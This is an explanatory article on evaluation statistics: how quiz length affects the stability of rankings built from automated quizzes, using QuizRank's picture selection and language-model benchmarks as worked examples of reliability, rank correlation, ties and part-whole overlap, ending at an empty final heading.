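# How Many Questions an Automated Quiz Needs for a Stable Ranking

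## What a quiz-based ranking is and why its length matters

An automated quiz ranks candidates by asking the same questions to or about each one and counting the correct answers. The candidates may be photographs, summaries of a document, or language models, the programs that power chatbots. The quiz may have five questions or several thousand. Each question takes time and money to write and run, so quiz builders have a reason to keep quizzes short. But a short quiz is a small sample of the possible questions, and another small sample can rank the same candidates differently.

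### How QuizRank works

*QuizRank* (Ji and Adar, 2025) uses a quiz of this kind to choose pictures for Wikipedia articles. Ji and Adar reason that an encyclopedia illustration is there to teach, so one can judge it like a lesson, by afterwards testing the learner, which in this case is a model.

A language model first reads the article and writes multiple-choice questions about features that a viewer could see. For Donatello's statue of David, it wrote questions about the statue's material, the figure's clothing and his expression. The prompt forbids naming the subject in the questions, because a model that had the name could answer "bronze" from its training data without using the picture. Next, the answerer, a vision-language model that accepts pictures as well as text, answers the questions from one picture. It is instructed to rely only on visible evidence, give its reasoning, and decline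 to answer if the picture does not settle the question. QuizRank then counts the correct answers for each picture and ranks the pictures by that count. In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote and answered the questions.

Ji and Adar ran this on 89 articles with four pictures each, three of the subject and one of a look-alike (such as a Chinese alligator for the caiman). When the look-alike scored almost as well as the pictures of the subject, a second prompt produced new questions about features that only the subject has.

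Ji and Adar did not fix the length of the quizzes. Longer descriptions gave the model more to ask about, so the quizzes had 4 to 11 questions, most often 5. A five-question quiz has only six possible scores, so ties are frequent. When Ji and Adar compared one genuine picture per article with the look-alike, the genuine picture won in 57 cases, lost in 6 and tied in 26. In their small test of quiz length, about six questions gave nearly the same ranking as ten, but they did not recommend a number.

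### What one question can do to the order

Suppose we use a quiz to rank four photographs of Donatello's David. Photograph A shows the figure from the waist up, B shows the whole statue from a distance, C is a close-up of the face that crops out the hat, and D shows only the back of the torso. The marks below are invented, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

| Photograph | Material | Hat | Expression | Object underfoot | Hair length | Correct |
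|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Deleting one question leaves a four-question quiz, and there are five ways to do it:

| Deleted question | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | A, then B and C level, then D |
| Material | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Unchanged |
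| Hat | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | A and C level, then B, then D |
| Expression | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A and B level, then C, then D |
| Object underfoot | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | A, C, B, D |
| Hair length | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A and B level, then C, then D |

Removing a single question changes the order in four of the five cases. For example, C beats B without the question about the object underfoot, while B beats C without the one about expression. Because each question is worth one mark, removing one can erase a lead but cannot reverse it. Removing two can reverse a lead. Without the questions about expression and hair length, B leads A by three to two.

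The same thing happens with real marks. Ji and Adar print a full set for gujia, a half-moon-shaped Indian pastry, against its round look-alike, chandrakala. The gujia picture scored three out of five and the chandrakala picture two. The two pictures would tie if either the question about shape or the one about which element was least likely to be a visual feature were removed. The question about the filling favored the wrong picture, because the answerer named the right ingredient for the chandrakala picture and gave no answer for the gujia. Fillings are hard to see inside a closed pastry, so the answerer probably relied more on inference than on the photograph.

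### The same structure when the candidates are models

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions marked by an agreed method, to compare language models. A model's score is its average mark over the questions, and the results fill a table like the one above, with models in place of photographs. AIMS's *Visual Riddles*, a dataset page from a Stanford laboratory, records whether each of 8 models answered each of 793 questions correctly. The main difference from QuizRank is that the language models being ranked also answer the questions.

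Written descriptions are closer to QuizRank's pictures. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, compared 13 models by the image captions they produce. A separate language model read each caption, without the image, and answered an average of 74 multiple-choice questions per image. *CaptionQA* (2025) has the same design, and its checks on the answering model included confirming that it declined to answer when it received no caption. *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (2025) applies the same process to summaries. A model answers questions from a summary, and its failures guide the next draft.

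### True scores and errors

Measuring how wrong a quiz's ranking is requires a definition of the right ranking. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides one for language models by treating the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. A candidate's true score is the average it would get over every question that someone could fairly ask, and the true ranking orders the candidates by true score. Nobody observes the true scores or the true ranking directly.

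The pool is an idealization. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They agree that the questions in each are in effect a sample from a larger set, but found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling even in part. QuizRank's pool may also be small, since a short article mentions a limited number of visible features. The model is still useful as long as readers remember its assumption about sampling.

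The mark of candidate c on question q then has three parts:

mark = T_c + d_q + e_cq

Here T_c is the candidate's true score, d_q is how much easier or harder than average the question is for all candidates, and e_cq is the remaining error. The variance of true scores between candidates is σ_c², and the variance of the error on one question is σ_e². If the errors on different questions are independent, the error in a candidate's average over n questions has variance σ_e²/n. Its standard deviation, or typical size, is therefore σ_e/√n, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

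Shared difficulty, d_q, does not affect the ranking, because every candidate gets the same questions and a hard quiz lowers all the averages by the same amount. The material question in the table is an extreme case, because it was answered correctly for all four photographs. Rast and Clayson (2026), in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, make the same point about people taking tests. Difficulty does matter for an absolute decision, such as whether a picture reaches 80%. It also matters when candidates get different quizzes, as a statue picture and a pastry picture would, so scores of 60% for the statue and 50% for the pastry don't show which picture is better.

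Some of the error comes from questions that happen to suit one candidate. The object under David's foot is visible only in photograph B, so a quiz with three questions about feet would put B first. This effect can be large even when the answers involve no chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. If each sampled question has a one-in-two chance of being one the first model gets right, its total has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better. For five questions, the standard deviation is 1.1 correct answers, which is larger than the gujia picture's lead of one.

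Guessing adds to the error. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so five such guesses have a 76% chance of producing at least one correct answer. QuizRank and CapProbe both let the answerer decline, which should remove much of this luck, though Huang and colleagues note that some lucky guesses remain. Forcing the answerer to guess would also shrink the real differences between scores. In CapProbe, GPT-4o's captions scored 34.4% overall, with 63.6% of questions declined, and those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.7%, with 26.3% declined. Random guesses on the declined questions would have raised those scores to about 50% and 75%, narrowing the gap from 34 points to 25.

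Finally, a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Asking each question several times and averaging the marks reduces this part of the error, but not the part that comes from an unlucky choice of questions. Wang measured both across many benchmarks and found that, when two models take the same questions, variation between attempts is typically the larger of the two.

Using a single σ_e² assumes that the error is equally large for every candidate. Rast and Clayson point out that this kind of assumption often fails. It cannot be exactly true of right-or-wrong marks, which have a variance of 0.25 for a candidate that gets half of its questions right and only 0.09 for one that gets 90% right. So σ_e² is best read as an average over the candidates.

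### Reliability and validity

Reliability, R, is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between candidates:

R = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_e²/n)

R runs from 0, where the ranking is pure luck, to 1, where the observed order is the true one. For example, if true scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (σ_c² = 0.04) and the error variance is 0.20 per question, the average score on a five-question quiz has an error variance of 0.20/5, or 0.04. R is then 0.5, meaning that half of the variance in observed scores comes from differences in true scores. A larger n shrinks the error term and raises R.

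R depends on the candidates as well as the quiz. If the same five questions are applied to four nearly identical photographs, σ_c² and R both drop sharply. True differences between candidates can account for very little of the variance in scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied benchmarks on which language models write open answers and other models grade them. On two of them, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, differences between the systems under test made up only 4.1 to 4.5% of the variance in scores. A single mark on either benchmark is therefore nearly worthless for ranking, and any confidence in the order has to come from averaging marks.

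*Signal and Noise* (2025), which covers 30 benchmarks and 375 language models, uses a related ratio. It divides a benchmark's ability to separate better models from worse ones by the random variation in its scores between training steps. Benchmarks with a higher ratio were more reliable for making decisions based on small experiments. However, this measure of noise is narrower than σ_e² because it excludes the random variation that comes from which questions are in the benchmark.

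A stable ranking can still lack validity. The joint standards of three American professional bodies define validity as how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a particular use, which Shepard (2016) calls the consensus definition. A quiz about the lighting in each photograph might rank the photographs with an R close to 1 and still be useless for choosing an encyclopedia illustration. Adding more questions about lighting would make the ranking more stable but no more useful for that purpose.

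To test validity, Ji and Adar recruited 320 participants to take the quizzes for 40 of the articles. The average scores of people and model on each picture had a correlation of 0.61. This is decent evidence, but not quite enough to support a ranking, because the figure pools pictures from all 40 articles. Some of the agreement may arise because certain quizzes were easier for people and model alike, and this shared difficulty doesn't affect the order of the four pictures within an article. However, Ji and Adar aimed for only two people per picture, and the noise in such small averages would lower the correlation.

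Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What longer quizzes cost

Asking more questions makes a ranking more reliable, but questions cost money, and the price varies widely. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of generating at least 50 synthetic tasks for each of 43 occupations at under $1,000, or less than 50 cents a task. For GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks written by professionals, the same paper estimates about $566,000 for 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations, or roughly $430 a task. It gives that estimate only low-to-medium confidence. Cheap questions also take time to check. Three annotators spent a total of 200 hours on CapProbe's 26,062 machine-written questions, which is about 28 seconds per question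 and more than half an hour per image.

Running the quiz can cost almost nothing. *OenoBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about wine, put 3,266 questions to 16 model configurations in two hours. Each configuration cost between one cent and a little over $10. At those prices there is little reason to limit the number of questions. But each question adds much more computing time when models reason at length before answering. In *Don't Pass@k* (2025), 20 models each took four 30-question mathematics tests 80 times. An answer took 140 seconds on average, and the tests used 7,445 hours of processor time in total. One more question on one of those tests, also repeated 80 times for each model, would have added about 62 hours.

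Tests of agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, cost even more. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports that running one model once through a set of more than 300 tasks can cost thousands of dollars, and it ran each model only once.

QuizRank's own quizzes take little computation by comparison, since five questions and four pictures make twenty answers per article. Their length is limited more by how much material the article contains. A model asked for more questions than an article can support will start to produce repeats, and two versions of one question do not give two independent errors. Huang and colleagues, who generated questions in bulk, began with 50,902 and had to discard 23% as near-duplicates.

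## How rank correlation measures agreement between two rankings

Ji and Adar used one statistic, Spearman's ρ, to summarize the effect of shortening their quizzes. Research on search engines, and much recent work on language models, uses Kendall's τ instead. Both equal 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and both average 0 when the rankings are unrelated. But on a long list of candidates, a ρ of 0.9 allows much more disagreement than a τ of 0.9.

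### Computing ρ and τ by hand

Suppose a long quiz ranks five photographs in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a short quiz ranks them B, C, A, D, E.

| Photograph | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in the long quiz | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank in the short quiz | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Difference, d | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| d² | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation computed on the ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to

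ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

where K is the number of candidates. Here Σd² is 6 and K is 5, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

Kendall's τ depends only on pairs. A pair is concordant if both quizzes put the same photograph ahead, and discordant if they disagree:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (K(K − 1)/2)

Five photographs make ten pairs. The quizzes rank two pairs, A and B and A and C, in opposite orders and the other eight in the same order, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The number of discordant pairs is also the number of swaps between neighboring photographs needed to turn one ranking into the other. Here, A has to swap places with C and then with B.

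The order B, A, C, E, D also has two discordant pairs, so its τ is 0.6 as well. But four photographs have each moved only one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ rises to 0.8. Because ρ squares the differences, one candidate that moves a long way lowers ρ more than several that each move a little.

τ is easier to interpret. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, define p as the probability that two rankings agree on a pair drawn at random, which makes τ equal to 2p − 1. The share of pairs in opposite order is therefore (1 − τ)/2. A τ of 0.6 means 20% of pairs, and a τ of 0.9 means 5%.

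In *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, Breck, Burger and colleagues tested an early automated quiz on entries to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their program marked the answers of 41 entries to 198 questions by looking for words from an answer key. The resulting ranking had a τ of 0.920 with the official one, which was based on three human judges per question. This means that about 33 of the 820 pairs of entries were in opposite order. Rankings based on a single human judge averaged 0.956, which NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* also gives as 18 swaps.

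### Converting between correlations

Many researchers report r, the ordinary correlation between two sets of scores. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), r determines the other two:

ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2)

τ = (2/π) arcsin(r)

| r | ρ | τ | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 33.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 25.3% |
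| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 20.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 14.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 10.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 4.5% |

ρ stays close to r throughout, while τ is much lower until both are nearly 1. An r of 0.9 may sound close to perfect, but it leaves one pair in seven in opposite order. A τ of 0.9 requires an r of about 0.988. Going the other way, a ρ of 0.9 corresponds to a τ of only 0.72.

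These figures are a rough guide for quizzes, since a score with six possible values cannot be normally distributed. The formula for ρ also assumes a long list of candidates. It is safer to compute both statistics from the data, as Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) do in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* when they predict models' benchmark scores from a few questions.

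### Ties

A quiz of n right-or-wrong questions has only n + 1 possible scores, so it cannot rank more than n + 1 candidates without ties. Suppose 20 language models take a five-question quiz. Even if they spread as evenly as possible over the six scores, 24 of the 190 pairs of models will tie. Real scores usually bunch together and produce more ties.

Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, reanalyzes an extreme case, a five-question section of the American law school admission test. A thousand examinees produced only about 30 patterns of right and wrong answers, and counting correct answers sorts the examinees into six groups. Giving some questions more weight than others could separate the patterns, but no scoring method can separate people whose answers are identical. Choi's estimate for perfect scorers was 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery depending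 on the estimation method, but each method gave all of them the same figure.

When candidates tie, we give each the average of the places they occupy, so two candidates sharing second and third place both get 2.5. We then calculate ρ as the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, because the formula with Σd² is not exact when there are ties.

There are several ways to handle ties when calculating τ, and the choice can affect the result greatly. In the earlier example with four photographs of Donatello's David, the five-question quiz put A first, B and C tied, and D last. Without the question about the hat, A and C tied for first, followed by B and then D. Four of the six pairs keep their order and none reverse. B and C tie only in the first ranking, and A and C tie only in the second.

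| Treatment of tied pairs | Calculation | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them all in the denominator (tau-a) | 4/6 | 0.67 |
| Remove each ranking's own ties from its share of the denominator (tau-b) | 4/√(5 × 5) | 0.80 |
| Leave out every pair that ties in either ranking | 4/4 | 1.00 |

The general formula for tau-b is

τ_b = (concordant − discordant) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂))

where P is the total number of pairs and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. For the same photographs, ρ with average ranks is 0.83.

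*The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) explains when to use tau-a and when to use tau-b. Tau-a suits comparing a ranking with a true order that has no ties, so that any tie in the ranking is a failure to tell two candidates apart. It equals the average τ over every possible way of breaking the ties. In the paper's example, an observer ties three of six items. The six ways of breaking that tie give values of τ from 0.2 to 0.6, and their average, 0.4, is tau-a. Tau-b suits comparing two observers when neither is known to be right. It is usually the better fit for comparing a short quiz with a full quiz, because the full quiz has ties and errors of its own.

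Leaving out tied pairs is riskier with short quizzes. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) leaves them out when comparing two rankings of 134 search runs, and finds τ values above 0.99. This probably makes little difference there, because scores averaged over many searches seldom tie. But a two-question quiz could tie most of its candidates and still get a perfect τ from the few pairs it orders.

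In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) used tau-b to compare rankings of 20 language models on 30-question mathematics tests, based on either one attempt at each question or 80. On the hardest test, ranking by plain accuracy gave an average tau-b of 0.79, so roughly a tenth of the pairs of models changed order even though the questions stayed the same.

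### Small numbers of candidates

QuizRank's main experiments rank four candidates. Without ties, four candidates have only 24 possible orders, so ρ moves in steps of 0.2. Swapping two neighbors in one of two identical rankings lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. Four of the 24 orders have a ρ of 0.8 or more with any given ranking, so two unrelated quizzes would agree that well by chance one time in six.

Averaging ρ over many articles smooths out the steps but hides how much ρ varies between them. Ji and Adar reran QuizRank on 40 articles with LLaMA-4-Scout and compared the rankings with GPT-4o's. The rankings were identical for 26 articles, while ρ was below 0.4 for six. These counts imply an average ρ between 0.79 and 0.85, but very few of the articles had a ρ close to that.

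Ji and Adar's result for quiz length, a ρ of just under 0.9 at six questions, is also an average over many articles. They do not state how many pictures each article had in that test. If each had four, with no ties, an average of 0.9 could mean that two neighboring pictures were swapped in half of the articles and the rankings agreed perfectly in the other half. It could also mean perfect agreement in nine-tenths of the articles and no correlation in the rest, which would be much worse for an editor working on one of the uncorrelated articles.

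With four untied pictures, an average ρ of 0.9 means that 4% to 8% of pairs are in opposite order, compared with 14% on a long list. The agreement in QuizRank may therefore be better than the conversion table suggests, although part-whole overlap, the agreement that comes from the two quizzes sharing questions, raises the figure.

### Where the 0.9 threshold comes from

Neither statistic has a natural cutoff for good agreement. The usual cutoff, a τ of 0.9, comes from TREC's tests of search systems, which score each system using human assessors' judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. Because assessors often disagree, Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether different judgments would change the ranking of the systems, and found that they changed it very little. According to *Overview of EIREX 2010*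 (2012), τ in that study ranged from 0.841 to 0.996 and averaged 0.938, and Voorhees concluded that correlations above 0.9 were reliable.

Yilmaz and colleagues trace the stronger claim, that rankings with a τ of 0.9 or higher are "effectively equivalent", to a later paper, Voorhees's *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents* (2001). They write that by 2008 most researchers who used τ aimed for 0.9 and called their rankings good if they passed it.

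The threshold made sense in its original setting. If replacing one competent assessor with another reverses about 3% of pairs, it is unreasonable to reject a cheaper method of evaluation for reversing 5%. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry et al., 2025) reproduced the underlying finding with modern neural search systems, although some of those systems did substantially worse under the new judgments.

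Researchers still use the threshold. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, Fernandes and Pereira (2026) replaced human relevance judgments with those of a model called Jev. On two collections, Jev's relevance levels matched those of the human experts only 55% and 65% of the time. Yet when 15 and 16 search systems were ranked using each set of judgments, τ between the two rankings was 0.90 to 0.93, because many disagreements canceled out in the averages.

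But Voorhees's comparison kept the queries fixed and changed the judgments, whereas shortening a quiz changes the questions. The original study doesn't show how much disagreement is acceptable when the questions change. The normal level of agreement also depends on how the scores are calculated. *Overview of EIREX 2010* compares 5,000 random pairs of judgment sets. The average τ was about 0.93 for two measures that used the first 100 search results, 0.87 for one that used only the first ten, and 0.74 for one that depended only on the position of the first relevant result. On the last two measures, ordinary disagreement between assessors would usually put τ below the 0.9 threshold. Scores from a five-question quiz also rest on very little information, so there is no good reason to judge them by a threshold based on much more detailed scores.

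### Objections to relying on τ

The value of τ depends on which candidates are compared. Adding a few obviously bad ones creates many pairs that any quiz will order correctly, which raises τ without making the quiz better. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) shows how large this effect can be, using 75 search systems that both human assessors and a language model had evaluated.

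| Systems included | τ | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | about 5% |
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 8% |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

The overall τ almost reaches the conventional threshold, but the system that the model ranked first came only fifth in the human assessors' ranking. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the disagreement could be noise, since people had judged only 27 queries. Even so, the 0.51 is more useful than the 0.89 to anyone choosing among the leading systems. Researchers can check how much a result depends on which systems are included by recomputing it on subsets, as Hariri and colleagues did with 1,000 random groups at each of three sizes (5, 10 and 15 models).

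τ also gives the same weight to errors at the top and the bottom of a ranking. Yilmaz and colleagues studied evaluations of the systems in TREC's eighth round in which assessors judged only the documents that at least one system had placed in its top six. The resulting ranking had a τ of 0.898 with the ranking from the full judgments. Among the ten worst systems τ was 0.909, but among the ten best it was only 0.156, which is barely better than a random order.

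A third problem is that τ ignores the size of the differences between scores. Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *When Rank Order Isn't Enough*, found that 22% to 37% of system pairs in 11 TREC collections did not differ significantly. Reversing one of these pairs lowers τ as much as reversing a pair with a large, well-established difference. A short quiz that matched the full quiz's order exactly would also get a τ of 1, even if the differences between its scores were too small to be meaningful. Kutlu and colleagues propose a version of τ with adjustable penalties, which can count an insignificant reversal for less and can also lower the result when a difference is significant in only one ranking. Another option is to report the minimum detectable difference, the smallest score gap at which a quiz orders two systems correctly with a stated frequency.

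Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, warned that decisions based on thresholds for τ were less reliable than researchers assumed. But τ is still a good description of how many pairs two rankings order differently, as long as researchers also report which candidates they included and how they handled ties.

### Measures that focus on the top

Yilmaz and colleagues proposed a version of τ, called AP correlation, that gives errors near the top more weight. It requires one ranking to serve as the reference. For each candidate in the other ranking except the first, we find the share of the candidates above it that the reference also places above it. AP correlation averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1:

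τ_ap = (2/(K − 1)) Σ (c_i/(i − 1)) − 1, summed from i = 2 to K

Here c_i is the number of candidates correctly placed above the one in position i. The share for second place depends on a single comparison, so one error there matters more than one error in eighth place, where the share depends on seven.

They illustrate the problem with eight systems whose correct order is 1 to 8. One evaluation ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Both rankings have five discordant pairs and a τ of 0.64. The formula gives an AP correlation of 0.24 for the first, which misorders the top four systems, and 0.77 for the second, which misorders the bottom four. When errors are spread evenly over the list, AP correlation and τ have the same expected value.

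The difference also appears in real data. In one TREC comparison that Yilmaz and colleagues examined, the assessments covered only the documents that a single search run had found. The resulting ranking had a τ of 0.954 with the official one, above the threshold, but the system it placed first was actually the eleventh best. AP correlation was lower, at 0.864. Urbano and Marrero later extended AP correlation to rankings with ties, which makes it usable for short quizzes.

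If the purpose of a quiz is to choose one candidate, a simpler measure is how often the short quiz picks the same winner as the full quiz. This measure can differ from rank correlation, as the David example shows. The five possible four-question quizzes have an average tau-b of 0.86 with the full quiz. But photograph A, the winner of the full quiz, leads alone in only two and shares first place in the other three. An editor who broke those ties with a coin toss would choose A 70% of the time.

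Each article contributes only a yes or a no to this measure, so the estimate is noisy. With 40 articles and a true rate of 80%, its standard error is about six percentage points. The measure also treats choosing a close second as no better than choosing the worst picture. To fix this, one can record how many marks below the winner the chosen picture scores on the full quiz. In the David example, a wrong toss picks a picture one mark out of five below the winner, so the editor loses 0.3 marks on average.

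## Comparing a short quiz with a long one

Researchers usually test whether a shorter quiz is enough by deleting questions from a longer one and checking how much the ranking changes. This takes almost no extra work because the marks already exist. But the questions in the short quiz are also in the long one, so the two rankings would agree to some extent even if every mark were random. Ji and Adar report a ρ of just under 0.9 between QuizRank's six-question and ten-question rankings, and an unknown amount of that agreement comes from the overlap alone.

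### The usual procedure

1. Put the same N questions to every candidate and store each mark, not only the totals.
2. Rank the candidates by their averages over all N questions. This is the reference ranking.
3. Choose a length n, smaller than N, and pick n of the questions at random without repeats.
4. Rank the candidates on those n questions alone, and compute ρ or τ with the reference ranking.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh random picks, preferably hundreds of times, and record the average and the spread.
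6. Do the same for other values of n and plot the results.

Within each draw, every candidate must keep the same questions, so that shared difficulty still cancels out.

When N is small, a program can go through every possible short quiz instead of sampling. Ten questions can form 210 different six-question quizzes, and 1,022 quizzes of one to nine questions. The five quizzes about Donatello's David, for example, were all the possible four-question quizzes.

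Ties are a problem for very short quizzes. A one-question quiz about the statue's material gives all four photographs the same mark, which leaves ρ undefined because equal ranks have no variance. Software often drops such quizzes without warning, and this raises the average ρ because the dropped quizzes are the ones that failed completely to separate the candidates. It is safer to count ρ as zero for these quizzes than to drop them.

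The spread in step 5 shows how much the choice of deleted questions matters, but it is a poor guide to how a newly written quiz would behave. As n approaches N, the spread shrinks to zero because the quizzes share more of their questions. For example, any two nine-question quizzes taken from the same ten questions share at least eight, so their rankings are similar even if both are unreliable.

### QuizRank's test of quiz length

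Ji and Adar ran a brief version of this procedure at the end of their evaluation. They generated ten questions per article, which in their experience covered the visible features of most subjects. They then removed questions at random to make quizzes of nine, eight and so on. For each article, they computed ρ between the shorter quiz's ranking of the pictures and the ten-question ranking. The correlation was just under 0.9 with about six questions, and it was higher than that for every longer quiz.

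They presented this as a matter of curiosity and did not recommend any number. They thought the best length was hard to know and probably varied with the subject. Six is also more than QuizRank normally used. The most common length in the main experiments was five, which falls below 0.9 by this test.

Their text leaves out much of what a reader needs to interpret the figure, including the number of articles, the number of pictures per article, the number of random deletions behind each point, the treatment of ties, and the spread of ρ across articles. They also don't say whether they reused the stored answers or had the model answer the shorter quizzes anew. New answers would add some noise and slightly lower the agreement.

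Another missing detail is whether the pictures included look-alikes. In the main experiments, GPT-4o answered 66% of questions correctly from pictures of the subject and only 30% from pictures of look-alikes. A gap that wide usually remains when a few questions are removed. Suppose a short quiz always ranked the look-alike last, as the full quiz did, but put the three genuine pictures in random order. The average ρ would still be 0.6, although the short quiz would not help an editor choose among the genuine pictures.

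### Why shared questions raise the correlation

Suppose four equally good photographs get every mark by coin toss, and one happens to do well on the first six questions. Those six marks also count toward its ten-question total, so it will probably rank high on the full quiz too. The two rankings then agree even though both are due to chance. This extra agreement is called part-whole overlap.

The model of marks from the first section shows how large it is. Leaving out shared difficulty, a candidate's average on the short quiz is its true score T_c plus an average error ē_n, and its average on the full quiz is T_c plus ē_N. The full quiz's error combines the errors on the questions that we kept and those that we deleted:

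ē_N = (n/N) ē_n + ((N − n)/N) ē_deleted

If errors on different questions are independent, the deleted questions contribute nothing to the covariance between the two quizzes. The kept questions contribute n/N times the variance of ē_n, which is σ_e²/n. Adding the variance of the true scores gives

covariance = σ_c² + (n/N)(σ_e²/n) = σ_c² + σ_e²/N

This happens to equal the variance of the full quiz's averages. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the expected correlation between the quizzes:

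r = √[(σ_c² + σ_e²/N) / (σ_c² + σ_e²/n)]

With no true differences between pictures, σ_c² is zero and the formula reduces to √(n/N). That gives 0.77 for six questions out of ten, 0.89 for eight and 0.95 for nine, so a quiz that measured nothing would pass 0.9 between eight and nine questions. QuizRank reached 0.9 at about six, which is some evidence that its quizzes detect real differences between pictures. But the result is much less impressive than 0.9 alone suggests, because a quiz that measured nothing would already reach 0.77 with six questions.

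The formula also has a simple form in terms of reliability:

r = √(R_n / R_N)

where R_n and R_N are the reliabilities of the short and full quizzes. Deleting questions therefore shows how reliable the short quiz is relative to the full one. It does not show whether either is reliable. If R_N is 0.3 and R_n is 0.27, the correlation between them is 0.95, and both rankings are mostly noise.

Overlap matters less when the short quiz is a small part of the long one. For 100 questions out of 10,000, √(n/N) is only 0.1, so a high correlation must come almost entirely from true differences. Overlap is a serious problem for QuizRank because its short quiz contains six of the long quiz's ten questions.

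### Working backward from QuizRank's 0.9

We can also turn the formula around and ask how reliable the quizzes must have been to produce a correlation of 0.9. The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from Ji and Adar. It assumes that errors are independent and equally large for all pictures, that σ_c² and σ_e² are the same for every article, and that their average ρ can stand in for the ordinary correlation r. Writing x for σ_c²/σ_e²,

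(x + 1/10) / (x + 1/6) = 0.9² = 0.81

which gives x ≈ 0.18. The reliability of n questions is x/(x + 1/n), or about 0.65 for ten questions and 0.52 for six. On these assumptions, nearly half of the variance in the six-question scores is error, despite the correlation of 0.9 with the full quiz.

The same value of x predicts how a quiz of any length would correlate with other references:

| Questions in the short quiz | With the full quiz, if there were no true differences | With the full quiz | With ten new questions | With the true scores |
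|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The correlation with the full quiz has to reach 1 at ten questions, because we are then comparing the quiz with itself. The correlation with ten new questions never exceeds 0.65. Going from six questions to ten appears to remove all the remaining disagreement with the full quiz, but it raises the correlation with the true scores only from 0.72 to 0.81.

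The figure of six depends on the length of the full quiz. If the full quiz had contained twenty questions about the same pictures, a short quiz would have needed about ten to reach 0.9. Roitero and colleagues (2019) similarly asked how a larger reference set changes the correlation curves in tests of search engines. Under this model, a larger reference set lowers the whole curve.

The reliability of 0.65 is very uncertain. The reliability of the ten-question quiz would be 0.56 if the correlation at six questions were 0.88 instead of 0.90, and 0.73 if the correlation were 0.92.

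The number of pictures matters even more. ρ is close to r on a long list of candidates, but on a short list it is lower on average. For normally distributed scores and K candidates,

average ρ = (6/(π(K + 1))) [arcsin(r) + (K − 2) arcsin(r/2)]

With four pictures, an r of 0.9 produces an average ρ of only 0.78. An average ρ of 0.9 would require an r of about 0.97, and the reliabilities would then be roughly 0.92 for ten questions and 0.87 for six. Overlap alone would produce an average ρ of 0.64 instead of 0.77. These figures are also rough because the formula ignores ties, which are common in quizzes this short.

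The published result could come from a mediocre quiz or a very good one. To show which, Ji and Adar would have to report the number of pictures and the spread, or compare the short quiz with something other than the questions it came from.

### What to use as the reference

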